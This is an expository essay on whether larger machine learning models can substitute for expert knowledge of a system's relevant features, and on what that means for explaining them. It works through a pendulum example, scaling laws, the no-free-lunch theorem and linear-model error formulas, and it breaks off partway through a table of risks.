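# Whether larger machine learning models can replace prior knowledge of a system's relevant features, and what this means for explaining them

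## Models, features and the two claims at issue

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training automatically adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs are close to recorded examples. Scientists and engineers use such models to predict the behavior of things such as molecules, the atmosphere and turbines. The part of the world that a model should predict or describe is its target system. In the older approach, a specialist decided which few measurements mattered and gave them to a fairly small model. Many teams now skip most of that step. They give raw data to a large neural network (a kind of model described below) and let training find whatever helps.

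The substitution claim is that a larger model can do as well without prior knowledge of the relevant features as a smaller model does with it. The explanation-limit claim is that replacing that knowledge with parameters limits how far anyone can explain the resulting model. Both claims are vague as stated, but the example of a swinging pendulum is enough to make them exact.

### One pendulum, two models

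Take a rigid arm half a metre long that swings from one end in front of a camera running at 60 frames per second. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) uses this system as a test case and gives its equations of motion:

$$\dot\theta=\Omega,\qquad \dot\Omega=-\frac{3g}{2L}\sin\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the arm from the vertical, $\Omega$ its angular velocity (how fast the angle changes), $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ the arm's length. The task is to predict the angle one frame later. For small swings $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$, and solving the simplified equations gives

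$$\theta_{\text{next}}=a\,\theta+b\,\Omega .$$

An expert chose the input variables, $\theta$ and $\Omega$. The parameters are $a$ and $b$. Training on recorded small swings would bring $a$ to about 0.996 and $b$ to about 0.0166 seconds, because the laws of mechanics give $a=\cos(\omega\Delta t)$ and $b=\sin(\omega\Delta t)/\omega$. Here $\omega=\sqrt{3g/2L}$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames.

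Now suppose that nobody knows any mechanics and has only the film. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* that one colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, whereas two numbers describe the pendulum's state completely. The second of these is velocity, which a single frame does not show. A model therefore needs at least two frames, or 98,304 numbers, to work out the two numbers that the expert wrote down.

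A relevant feature is a variable, or a combination of variables, on which the behaviour to be predicted depends. The angle is a relevant feature that many pixels together determine, but no single pixel is a relevant feature. The expert's formula has given features, and a network that starts from pixels has to compute some equivalent of them to reach its answer. These internal quantities are learned features, which come from training and which no person specified. A modeller can put prior knowledge into the architecture, the training objective and the data, as well as the choice of inputs.

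What does the network compute? In the standard definitions, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function $\sigma$. A common choice of $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A layer is a row of neurons that all read the same inputs, and the next layer reads their outputs. A three-layer network for the pendulum looks like this:

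$$h_1=\sigma(W_1x+c_1),\qquad h_2=\sigma(W_2h_1+c_2),\qquad \theta_{\text{next}}=W_3h_2+c_3$$

The list $x$ holds the pixel values. The parameters are the weights, held in the tables $W$, and the constants, held in the lists $c$. The learned features are in $h_1$ and $h_2$. Without $\sigma$, the three lines would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could represent only what a linear formula can. With 100 neurons in the first layer, $W_1$ alone contains 9.8 million weights, while the expert's formula has two.

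Learned features are sometimes familiar. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the later positions of a simulated damped pendulum from its past ones. The network had to pass everything through a few internal units. After training, one unit encoded the frequency of the swing, another the damping factor, and the spare units stayed at zero.

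### Training error, test error and what fills the gap

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model is, for instance as the squared difference between the predicted and the true angle, averaged over examples. Training usually uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights $w$ and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply: $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_t)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.

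A model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so modellers hold some data back to check it on examples not used in training. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* used 960 of its 1,200 filmed pendulum sequences for training, 120 for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 120 for a final test. Training error is the average error on the training data, and test error is the average error on the test data. A model overfits when it lowers training error in a way that raises test error, for example by reproducing the flicker of the camera in each training frame.

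Adding parameters to a model worsens overfitting only up to a point, contrary to the textbook expectation. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show this by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to noisy samples. Test error first falls, then climbs to a peak where the number of parameters equals the number of samples, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. A model with more parameters than training examples is overparameterised. The pendulum network is heavily overparameterised. If each of the 960 sequences yielded a hundred pairs of frames, there would be 96,000 examples for almost ten million weights.

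In that situation, countless settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but give different predictions for new frames. Which of them training reaches depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method favour some functions over others that fit equally well. In the polynomial example, this bias has two sources. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the solution with the smallest coefficients, and with the particular polynomials that Lavie and colleagues use, small coefficients go with low degrees. The procedure therefore fits as much of the data as it can with smooth curves before using wiggly ones.

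Every method has such a bias. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that, without assumptions about the source of the data, no learning algorithm beats all others across all possible tasks. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, cites this theorem as the reason specialised architectures exist. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a review of machine learning in fundamental physics, therefore treats the open choice as which bias to use and how explicitly to encode it. In the substitution claim, a model "without prior knowledge" lacks knowledge of the particular system's relevant features but still has more general assumptions.

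### Three quantities under one word

"Scaling" can mean adding parameters (widening the pendulum network's first layer from 100 neurons to 1,000), adding data (filming 12,000 swings instead of 1,200) or adding computation (doing more arithmetic during training, for instance by going through the same film more times). The computation $C$ needed for training grows roughly with the product of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training examples $P$, so increasing either also increases $C$.

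Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how error falls as these quantities grow. The version for parameters that Lavie and colleagues give amounts to

$$E(N)\approx E_\infty+A\,N^{-\alpha_N}$$

where $E(N)$ is the test error of a model with $N$ parameters, $A$ is a constant, $\alpha_N$ is the scaling exponent and $E_\infty$ is a floor that no number of parameters gets below. A second formula of the same shape, with its own exponent $\alpha_P$, holds for data. Small exponents mean slow progress. If $\alpha_N$ were 0.1, halving the part of the error above the floor would take about a thousand times as many parameters. The floor has a plain meaning for the pendulum: a network that sees only one frame at a time lacks the velocity, and widening its layers does not put the velocity into the picture.

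Each formula holds only while the other quantities are plentiful. Using ten times the parameters on the same 960 sequences can therefore give a different result from using ten times the parameters on ten times the film. The best way to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and data depends on the exponents. If the exponents are equal, a budget a hundred times larger should go into ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Lavie and colleagues also warn that the exponents change with how the data are prepared and how the network trains.

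### What the substitution claim asserts

Let $E_K$ be the test error of the smaller model, which is built with knowledge of the relevant features. The substitution claim is that some larger model built without that knowledge, with $N$ parameters, $P$ examples and $C$ units of computation, reaches a test error $E(N,P,C)\le E_K$.

That statement allows $P$ and $C$ to exceed the levels the smaller model needed. Rezaee, who reviewed attempts to replace specialised architectures with language models, distinguishes several meanings of "replace", four of which apply here. A model may match another's accuracy, match it from equally few examples, match it with equally little computation, or be equally practical to run. None of these implies the next. The substitution claim concerns accuracy achieved with more data and computation, so any evidence for it should report how much of each the larger model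 needed.

A fair comparison also requires that both models face the same test cases and that the answers have not leaked into the training data. The models should have access to the same information about the system. Rezaee gives an example of an unfair comparison, in which a method for completing databases of facts beat its structural rivals while reading text descriptions that the rivals never received. The result can also depend on which cases are tested. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which concerns models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments, reports that model scale limited transfer to new kinds of experiment but did not limit prediction within the kinds used for training. A conclusion about whether a larger model can replace prior knowledge therefore applies to a particular range of cases, such as small swings of this pendulum,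 all of its swings, or swings of pendulums of other lengths.

People hold the claim in three strengths.

The weak form of the claim is that, with enough scale, a model eventually predicts as well as an expert. For the pendulum, this means that a large enough network trained on enough film can predict as well from pixels as an expert can from the angle and the angular velocity. The network cannot do better than an expert who has the right variables and the right equation.

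The strong form of the claim is that, with enough scale, a flexible model outperforms the expert's model, which requires the expert to have left something out. The two-parameter formula leaves something out because it replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. If someone releases the arm from the horizontal, its true period is about 18 per cent longer than the formula implies. More recordings do not fix this, because no values of $a$ and $b$ turn a straight-line relation into a sine. A network trained on large swings does not have this restriction. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of situation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. In their simulation, ten variables out of a thousand matter, and the expert picks nine of them plus one that is irrelevant. The expert's model improves quickly and then stalls, and with enough data it is overtaken by a flexible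 model that started with all thousand variables. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay often cited in this debate, Sutton (2019) asserts the strong form for all of artificial intelligence, writing that general methods that draw on computation "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

Sutton's reason is the falling price of computation, which leads to the economic form of the claim, that scale is the cheaper way to reach a given test error. For the pendulum, this means comparing the cost of film, computing time and staff with the cost of finding out what matters about pendulums. The economic form can be false where the strong form is true, if overtaking the expert costs more than the improvement is worth. It can also become true or false without any change in the models, because prices change. Researchers who model materials atom by atom face it as a budgeting problem. *Six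 Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) frames the choice as whether to invest in architectures with more physics in them, in larger models, or in more or better data.

### What the explanation-limit claim asserts

The expert's formula is easy to explain. Each input is a quantity with a name, and each parameter answers to something in the world: from $a$ one can calculate $\omega$, and from $\omega$ the length of the arm. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model of this kind elementwise representational, since every element of it stands for some element of the phenomenon. Their own example predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. A straight line through the pupils' grades in Portuguese has a slope of 0.77, which a reader can interpret at once as the strength of the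 association. A three-layer network cuts the squared test error from 16.0 to 8.9, and nobody can say what any one of its weights stands for. (The network also had all the other recorded attributes of the pupils to work with, so the fall in error is not the effect of the added parameters alone.)

The explanation-limit claim generalises from such cases. People who choose a model's features can say what each one is and why it is there, but when training produces the features, someone has to reconstruct that account afterwards, if it exists at all. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of brain scans. A psychiatrist who selects cortical thickness as a variable can defend the choice by the standards of psychiatry, but it is hard to tell whether a feature that a network constructed from the same scans reflects any psychiatric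 consideration. This condition is usually called opacity, which means that a person does not know the elements of a process that matter for judging or understanding its result. Philosophers disagree about what causes opacity and whether it can be removed.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that scaling has reduced the *need* for explanation, since developers can now improve a model without understanding it. Many models could therefore go unexplained simply because nobody tried to explain them. This observation is easy to confuse with the explanation-limit claim, which is about what happens when someone does try.

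"Explain" can also apply to either the model or the system. Explaining the model means saying why it gives the outputs it gives, while explaining the system means saying why the pendulum swings as it does. Someone who knows no mechanics can fit $a$ and $b$ to a table of measurements and account for every output of the formula, yet be unable to say why a longer arm swings more slowly. Conversely, someone could vary the arm's length in the films and use the predictions of a network they cannot explain to discover how the period depends on length. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a common view that opaque models limit scientific understanding of the physical system because it is difficult to extract explanations from them. This link between the two kinds of explanation needs its own argument, and it matters in fields such as neuroscience. With the Hodgkin–Huxley equations,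 researchers can describe a nerve impulse using four variables and explain it by sodium flowing in fast and potassium flowing out slowly. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* raises the worry that researchers who use a large network trained on neural recordings may end up understanding neither the brain nor the model of it.

Either of the two main claims could be true while the other is false. Suppose that a network trained on film matched the expert's formula, and that its internal quantities were the angle and the angular velocity. Parameters would have replaced the expert's knowledge, and the network could still be explained. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) came close to finding such quantities. They trained a small network on simulated pendulum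 videos and recovered two internal coordinates that correspond smoothly to angle and angular velocity, although they had built in the assumptions that the same description works for past and future and that the state changes little between frames. Suppose instead that the large network never matched the formula, however much film it was trained on. The substitution claim would be false for pendulums, and the network's ten million weights would be no easier to interpret.

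## What counts as prior knowledge of relevant features

The substitution claim compares a model built with prior knowledge to a larger model built without it, so whether it is true depends on what counts as prior knowledge. A team that uses training to find the relevant features of a pendulum has still decided to film it and chosen a frame rate and a type of network. Some of those decisions draw on what people know about pendulums.

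### Five kinds of knowledge and where they enter

The most familiar kind of prior knowledge is knowing which variables matter. It enters a model through the choice of inputs, as when a psychiatrist selects cortical thickness from a brain scan.

Knowing which combinations of variables matter can save far more data. Friction in a smooth pipe depends on the fluid's density $\rho$, speed $v$ and viscosity $\mu$, and on the pipe's diameter $D$. When expressed as a dimensionless coefficient, the friction depends on these four quantities only through the Reynolds number, $\mathrm{Re}=\rho vD/\mu$. Testing every combination of ten values of each quantity would take 10,000 measurements, but an engineer who knows to vary only the Reynolds number needs about ten. Chemists similarly use descriptors, which are numbers calculated from a molecule's structure. For example, the surface area of a drug's polar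 atoms helps predict whether it will pass through a cell membrane. People usually supply these combinations to a model as inputs too.

Symmetries and conservation laws can enter almost anywhere. A pendulum's swing to the left mirrors its swing to the right, so a modeller can flip every film and add the copies to the training data. Alternatively, the modeller can choose an architecture whose predicted angle always changes sign when the film is flipped. This is an instance of equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. Without friction, the pendulum also conserves its energy, which is proportional to $E=\tfrac12\Omega^2-\tfrac{3g}{2L}\cos\theta$. If a network predicts both angle and velocity, the modeller can put this law into the training objective:

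$$\mathcal{L}=(\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{next}})^2+\lambda\,(\hat E-E)^2$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the predicted angle, $\hat E$ the energy of the predicted state, $E$ the energy one frame earlier, and $\lambda$ the weight the modeller gives the law.

Governing equations and causal structure fix the form of the model itself. Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, give the example of the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and removed ($R$). The number of infected people changes as

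$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{S}{N}I-\gamma I$$

where $\beta$ is the infection rate and $\gamma$ the rate at which people recover or die. No term returns anyone to the susceptible group, because the modellers assume on immunological grounds that survivors are immune. Data only settle the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

The fifth kind is knowing which data to collect and how to label them. Termine and colleagues describe a 2011 classifier by Capriotti and Altman that separates cancer-causing mutations from harmless ones. Before anyone could train it, somebody had to establish which known mutations cause cancer.

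Prior knowledge can enter a single system through its inputs, architecture, training objective and training data. The main example in Andrews (2025), *The Immortal Science of ML*, is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its inputs include related sequences from other organisms, because parts of a protein that touch tend to mutate together. The architecture keeps a separate record for every pair of amino acids, and the training objective penalises impossible bond geometry. The training data are protein structures that biologists had already determined by experiment.

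### The case for leaving it out

Sutton argues from the history of artificial intelligence that building in researchers' knowledge helps for a while, but then progress levels off and breakthroughs come from scaling up search and learning instead. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle but do in practice, because working on one takes time from the other and built-in knowledge complicates methods in ways that make them harder to scale.

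These cases differ from problems in the sciences. A chess or Go program has the exact rules and can generate as many games as its computing power allows, but nobody can generate real protein structures that way. Sutton is also not entirely consistent about symmetry. The essay lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, yet it says that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small table of weights at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears.

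Chris Anderson's claim about science in *The End of Theory*, a 2008 essay in *Wired*, is much broader than the substitution claim, which concerns only prediction. In the passage that *Big data* quotes and disputes, he claims that correlation replaces causation once there are enough data, and that "science can advance even without coherent models or unified theories". Five years later, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier went further and argued, as *Big Data and the Little Big Bang* recounts, that complete datasets make sampling obsolete. But whether there are "enough data" depends on what someone chose to vary when collecting them. A million films of arms of the same length contain no correlation between length and period, and someone has to suspect that length matters before varying it.

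The most careful version comes from Napoletani, Panza and Struppa (2021). *The Agnostic Structure of Data Science Methods* uses "agnostic science" for the practice of answering questions about a phenomenon without understanding it. Its main example is the DNA microarray, a chip with thousands of tiny sites that each hold short strands of DNA. Researchers take messenger RNA, the molecules that carry genes' instructions for making proteins, from a patient's tissue, mark it with a fluorescent dye and drop it onto the chip. The more RNA binds to a site, the more brightly the site glows. The brightness values for patient $i$ form a list $X_i$, and training looks for a function $F$ with $F(X_i)=1$ for patients who have a disease and $F(X_i)=0$ for the rest, which doesn't require anyone to know how the genes cause the disease.

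Napoletani and colleagues use the term "microarray paradigm" for the underlying belief that, given enough sufficiently diverse data about a phenomenon, we can answer all relevant questions about it. In their first paper on the subject, *Agnostic Science. Towards a Philosophy of Data Analysis*, they wrote "most relevant questions" instead. They call the corresponding use of mathematics "forcing". For example, an analyst who treats a quantity that comes in whole steps as if it were smooth, just to use calculus, is forcing. The technique is justified if it makes the data tractable, whether or not it resembles anything in the phenomenon.

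On their account, size alone does not make a method agnostic. PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages, runs on an enormous network of links, and no one can follow its calculation page by page. But its designers began by assuming that a page's importance depends on its centrality in that network, and mathematicians can prove what the calculation converges to.

Napoletani and colleagues also limit their claim. They would not base cancer therapy on microarrays alone, and they accept that agnostic results do not generalise or hold at a different scale. They expect the approach to work best where variables depend strongly on one another and the relations between them are robust, which they think is likely in biological, social and economic systems. But judging whether a system meets those conditions requires some knowledge of it.

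### The reply that no model is free of theory

Andrews rejects the idea that machine learning can do without prior theory. Andrews argues that machine learning is a form of induction, or inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that induction always needs assumptions that go beyond the observations. People rely on theory when they formulate the problem, collect the data, design and train the model, and judge the results. Even the decision to cool an instrument depends on the theoretical knowledge that heat adds noise.

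It is hard to deny that machine learning depends on theory, partly because "theory" has become so broad. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* defines it as any prior commitment or conjecture about the nature of the target system. By that definition, pointing a camera at a pendulum counts as theory. But larger models might still replace prior knowledge of the relevant features, which is only one kind of commitment a modeller has. Andrews's claim that induction does not lie on a scale between more and less theoretical would rule this out, but it seems too strong. The expert who wrote down $\theta$, $\Omega$ and the form of the equation contributed more knowledge of pendulums than the person who supplied pixels, even if both contributed some.

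Andrews also compares a success with a failure. AlphaFold 2 succeeded with a great deal of explicit theory. The failure comes from research on gene activity in single cells, where biologists routinely compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional plot and look for clusters. When Chari and Pachter tested this procedure on a known shape, the plot hid the shape and showed groupings that were not there. Andrews blames the wish to avoid theory, but AlphaFold's developers could also check its predictions against known structures, while biologists exploring new cell data usually have no correct answer to compare with the plot. The lack of a check could explain the failure just as well.

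Termine and colleagues take a middle position that is more useful here. They call a step in building a model theory-indifferent if it can be done without reference to the field's theory. Choosing a loss function often qualifies, since the same measure of average error can be used for predicting cancer risk and income. Theory can still enter the finished model through the data, a process they call theory-infection. For example, biologists organise their databases around biological concepts, and a network trained on such a database takes on some of that organisation even if its builders never thought about it.

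They also count the choice of architecture as theory-indifferent, because engineers choose convolution for images in general, whether the images show cats or melanomas. That is how engineers reason, but convolution still builds an assumption about the world into the model. It works for photographs of skin because a melanoma is still a melanoma wherever it appears in the picture, a fact an engineer can rely on without consulting a dermatologist.

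### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Andrews supports this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which Rezaee also gives as the reason for specialised architectures. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule, however sensible, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time.

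The general theorem for sorting cases into two classes has the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\sim\mathcal{U},\;Z\sim\mathcal{D}^n}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}\setminus Z}(A(Z))\big]=\tfrac12$$

A learning algorithm $A$ receives a training sample $Z$ of $n$ cases from a true relation $\mathcal{D}$ between cases and labels. Its error on cases outside the sample is $L_{\mathcal{D}\setminus Z}$. The average is over all possible relations, weighted equally (the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$).

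The theorem's result depends on that equal weighting. Under it, three tasty breakfasts are no evidence about the fourth, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the uniform distribution as an assumption that learning is impossible. The result therefore does not show that all algorithms are equally good at predicting pendulums, or anything else in a world with regularities. The theorem still implies that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every possible situation, so each needs an inductive bias.

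Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many algorithms explicitly take this bias as a second input. A procedure that finds the best-fitting function in a class chosen by the user has a guarantee relative to that class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that such a justification is never absolute. Given enough small and large swings, fitting $a$ and $b$ will produce nearly the best straight-line rule for the pendulum, but the guarantee doesn't establish whether the rule should be a straight line.

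*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a very general bias, a preference for simple functions, gives a network an advantage on many unrelated problems. The argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. Almost all random sequences are incompressible, and at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real datasets, however, compress well, so a preference for simplicity suits them. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, including airline delays and advertising clicks, into images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the networks did well enough to yield mathematical guarantees on their error for new cases.

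The theorem leaves the substitution claim open because the bias it requires need not be knowledge of the target system. The experiment with tables shows that a general bias works better than guessing, but not that it works as well as specific knowledge, or how much extra data it would need to do so.

### Three hard cases

A language model trained on scientific text has no pendulum equation in its architecture, and its builders may never have thought about pendulums, but it can still write the equation down because physicists have published it in many books and papers. If such a model predicts a swing correctly, this is weak evidence for the substitution claim, since the training text already described the relevant features. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone's knowledge of the system reached the model than whether the builders had it. One way to separate the effects of text and architecture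 is to test untrained networks. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, assigns higher probability to simpler number sequences, and so do untrained networks of the same design with random weights. This general bias toward simplicity therefore comes with the architecture, unlike the pendulum equation, which has to come from the text.

The microarray is a harder case, because it gave its name to the belief that data can replace understanding. Its makers attach the DNA strands to the chip before any patient is tested. Biologists measure messenger RNA because they know that it affects which proteins a cell makes. If a gene has no matching strand, a larger network can at best estimate its activity from the other genes. Termine and colleagues report a distinction by the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch that fits this well. Such methods depend on theory externally,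 because someone must pick variables likely to be relevant to the question, but not internally, because nobody assumes how those variables relate. With the chip, scientists supply thousands of candidate variables and use training to find the few that matter.

Automated feature engineering relies on less prior knowledge. With brain scans, a convolutional network computes its own features in place of the psychiatrist's list of measurements. Developers can also automate the choice of network by training many candidates and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out cases. Comparing many candidates requires little held-out data. With 10,000 held-out cases and a thousand candidates, a standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use implies, with 99 per cent confidence, that the chosen network's true error rate is at most 2.4 percentage points above its measured one. With a million candidates,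 the margin rises to 3.0 points. However, people still decide which patients to scan, and psychiatrists supply the diagnoses that serve as labels.

"Scaling instead of knowing" therefore mostly means doing without knowledge of which recorded variables matter, how they combine and what equations govern them. Modellers also drop some symmetries but keep others, often describing them as engineering, as with convolution. They usually still rely on knowledge of what to measure and how to label it, which is easy to overlook because other people supplied it earlier. Even the pendulum network that starts from pixels outputs the angle, so whoever labelled the film already knew the angle was worth predicting.

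## Extra parameters in place of variable selection: the linear case worked out

Nobody can yet calculate how much extra data a large neural network needs to make up for missing knowledge of a particular system. For linear models, mathematicians can. A linear model predicts a quantity $y$ from $d$ measured variables by multiplying each variable by a weight and adding up the results:

$$y=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_dx_d+\text{noise}$$

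The model has one parameter for each variable, the weight $\beta_j$. An expert who decides that a variable is irrelevant removes its weight. Someone without that knowledge can keep every variable and learn all the weights in training, so here the alternative to choosing variables is a larger model. There are $n$ training examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the part of $y$ that no variable predicts.

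### Ten relevant variables among a thousand

Thompson and colleagues compare four models in their simulation. The expert's model contains nine of the ten relevant variables, and an oracle model contains all ten and no others. A flexible model contains all thousand candidate variables and is fitted by least squares, which means choosing the weights that give the smallest squared error on the training examples. A regularised model also contains all thousand, but its training includes a penalty on large weights, called the Lasso.

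The typical (root-mean-square) error of least squares, leaving aside the noise itself, is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ counts the variables in the model. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, $n$ examples determine each weight with an error variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. The mistakes in $d$ weights add up to a squared error of about $\sigma^2d/n$, and taking the square root gives the rate. An irrelevant variable costs as much as a relevant one, because training gives it a small weight that fits noise. The oracle has 10 variables and the flexible model 1,000, so the flexible model should need about a hundred times as many examples for the same error. In the simulation it took 1,500 observations to match what the oracle achieved with 15.

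The Lasso chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-x_i^{\top}\beta\big)^2+2\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\beta_j|$$

where $x_i$ lists the variables for example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every increase in a weight costs the same amount, however small the weight is. A variable that improves the fit by less than this cost gets a weight of exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression, does not have this effect, because its cost almost vanishes near zero. Ridge regression therefore shrinks weights but rarely eliminates any.

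With the Lasso, the typical error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the number of variables that matter (10 in the simulation) and $d$ is still the number of candidates (1,000). The logarithm comes from chance correlations. Among many irrelevant variables, a few will happen to line up with the noise, and $\lambda$ has to be large enough to suppress the worst of them. The worst chance correlation grows very slowly as candidates are added. Going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies the data that least squares needs by a thousand, but only doubles what the Lasso needs. Bellec, Lecué and Tsybakov (2016), in *Slope meets Lasso*, show that a well-tuned Lasso does slightly better still, with $\log(d/s)$ in place of $\log d$. Apart from constant factors, no method can improve on that rate across all problems with $s$ relevant variables.

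The regularised model in the simulation needed 175 observations to match the oracle. Assuming that only a few variables matter, without assuming which, therefore cuts the requirement from 1,500 observations to 175, a factor of more than eight. This assumption is a general inductive bias that a modeller can try on almost any system. The oracle also knows which variables matter, and that specific knowledge cuts the requirement from 175 to 15, a further factor of almost twelve.

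That bias also helps only under certain conditions. The guarantee of Bellec and colleagues requires that no small group of variables nearly duplicates another. In *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso*, Pathak and Ma (2024) constructed sets of inputs for which the Lasso's error exceeds that of the best possible method by a factor that grows as a power of $n$, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

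Regularisation also saves much less computation than data. Reading the training data once means handling $n\times d$ numbers, which is 150 for the oracle, 175,000 for the regularised model and 1.5 million for the flexible one. By this crude measure, the regularised model needs more than a thousand times as much computation as the oracle, though less than twelve times as many examples. Thompson and colleagues extend the argument to overparameterised networks. Error falls at best in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. If the number of parameters has to grow along with the examples, training then takes sixteen times as much arithmetic. Measuring only the extra data therefore underestimates the resources needed to replace prior knowledge, which matters for the economic form of the substitution claim.

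### An exact formula for the error

The rates above leave out constants, and the one for least squares assumes more examples than variables. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) derive the exact expected squared error on new cases, including for models with more variables than examples. They assume that the $D$ candidate variables are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The modeller includes a set $T$ of $p$ variables, leaves out the rest, $T^c$, and fits the model by least squares. If several sets of weights give the same best fit to the training data, the modeller uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

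The signal that a group of variables carries is the sum of their squared true weights. Write $B_T=\|\beta_T\|^2$ for the included signal and $B_{T^c}=\|\beta_{T^c}\|^2$ for the omitted signal. With fewer variables than examples ($p\le n-2$), the risk, or expected squared error, is

$$\big(B_{T^c}+\sigma^2\big)\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

The omitted signal appears next to the noise because the omitted variables are independent of the included ones. The model cannot predict their contribution, so that contribution acts as additional noise. The 1 in the second bracket stands for the noise in the new case, and the fraction stands for the error that noise in the training data causes in the estimated weights. This error grows with every variable included and becomes very large as $p$ approaches $n$.

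The expert's error levels off because, as $n$ grows, the fraction in the formula goes to zero but the omitted signal stays. Suppose the ten relevant variables have equal weights, the total signal is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. The variable the expert missed then carries a tenth of the signal, so the expert's error (not counting noise) can never fall below 0.1. The flexible model overtakes the expert at about 1,400 examples. If the missed variable carried only a hundredth of the signal, the flexible model would need about 5,000. The strong form of the substitution claim thus holds here, but the less the expert missed, the more examples the flexible model needs. It would need still more if the missed variable were correlated with some of the other nine, because they would partly substitute for it in the expert's model.

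With more variables than examples ($p\ge n+2$), the risk is

$$B_T\left(1-\frac np\right)+\big(B_{T^c}+\sigma^2\big)\left(1+\frac{n}{p-n-1}\right)$$

We can picture the true weights as an arrow in a space with $p$ dimensions. Each training example measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, so $n$ examples cover $n$ directions, and the smallest solution has no component in any of the others. Because the examples point in random directions, they capture on average a share $n/p$ of the arrow's squared length, and the remaining $1-n/p$ is lost signal.

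The rest of the error comes from fitting noise. The model reproduces its training data exactly, noise included, but this does less harm as $p$ grows. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give an intuitive reason in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. With more variables, training can spread the same fit over more, smaller weights, so adding variables works like a stronger penalty on large weights. The lost signal and the fitted noise lie in perpendicular directions, so their squared lengths add up.

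The expected error is infinite between the two cases, for $p$ from $n-1$ to $n+1$. When there are exactly as many weights as examples, usually only one choice of weights fits every example, and those weights may have to be enormous to fit the noise.

### Random selection against informed selection

Belkin and colleagues work through an example with 100 candidate variables, 40 training examples, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 1/25. In one version, the modeller knows nothing about the variables and adds them in random order, so $p$ variables carry on average a share $p/100$ of the signal. In the other, which they call "prescient", the modeller adds the variables from most to least important. The squared weight of the $j$th variable is proportional to $1/j^2$, so the first variable carries 61 per cent of the signal. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives the following risks.

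| Variables included | Random order | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.17 |
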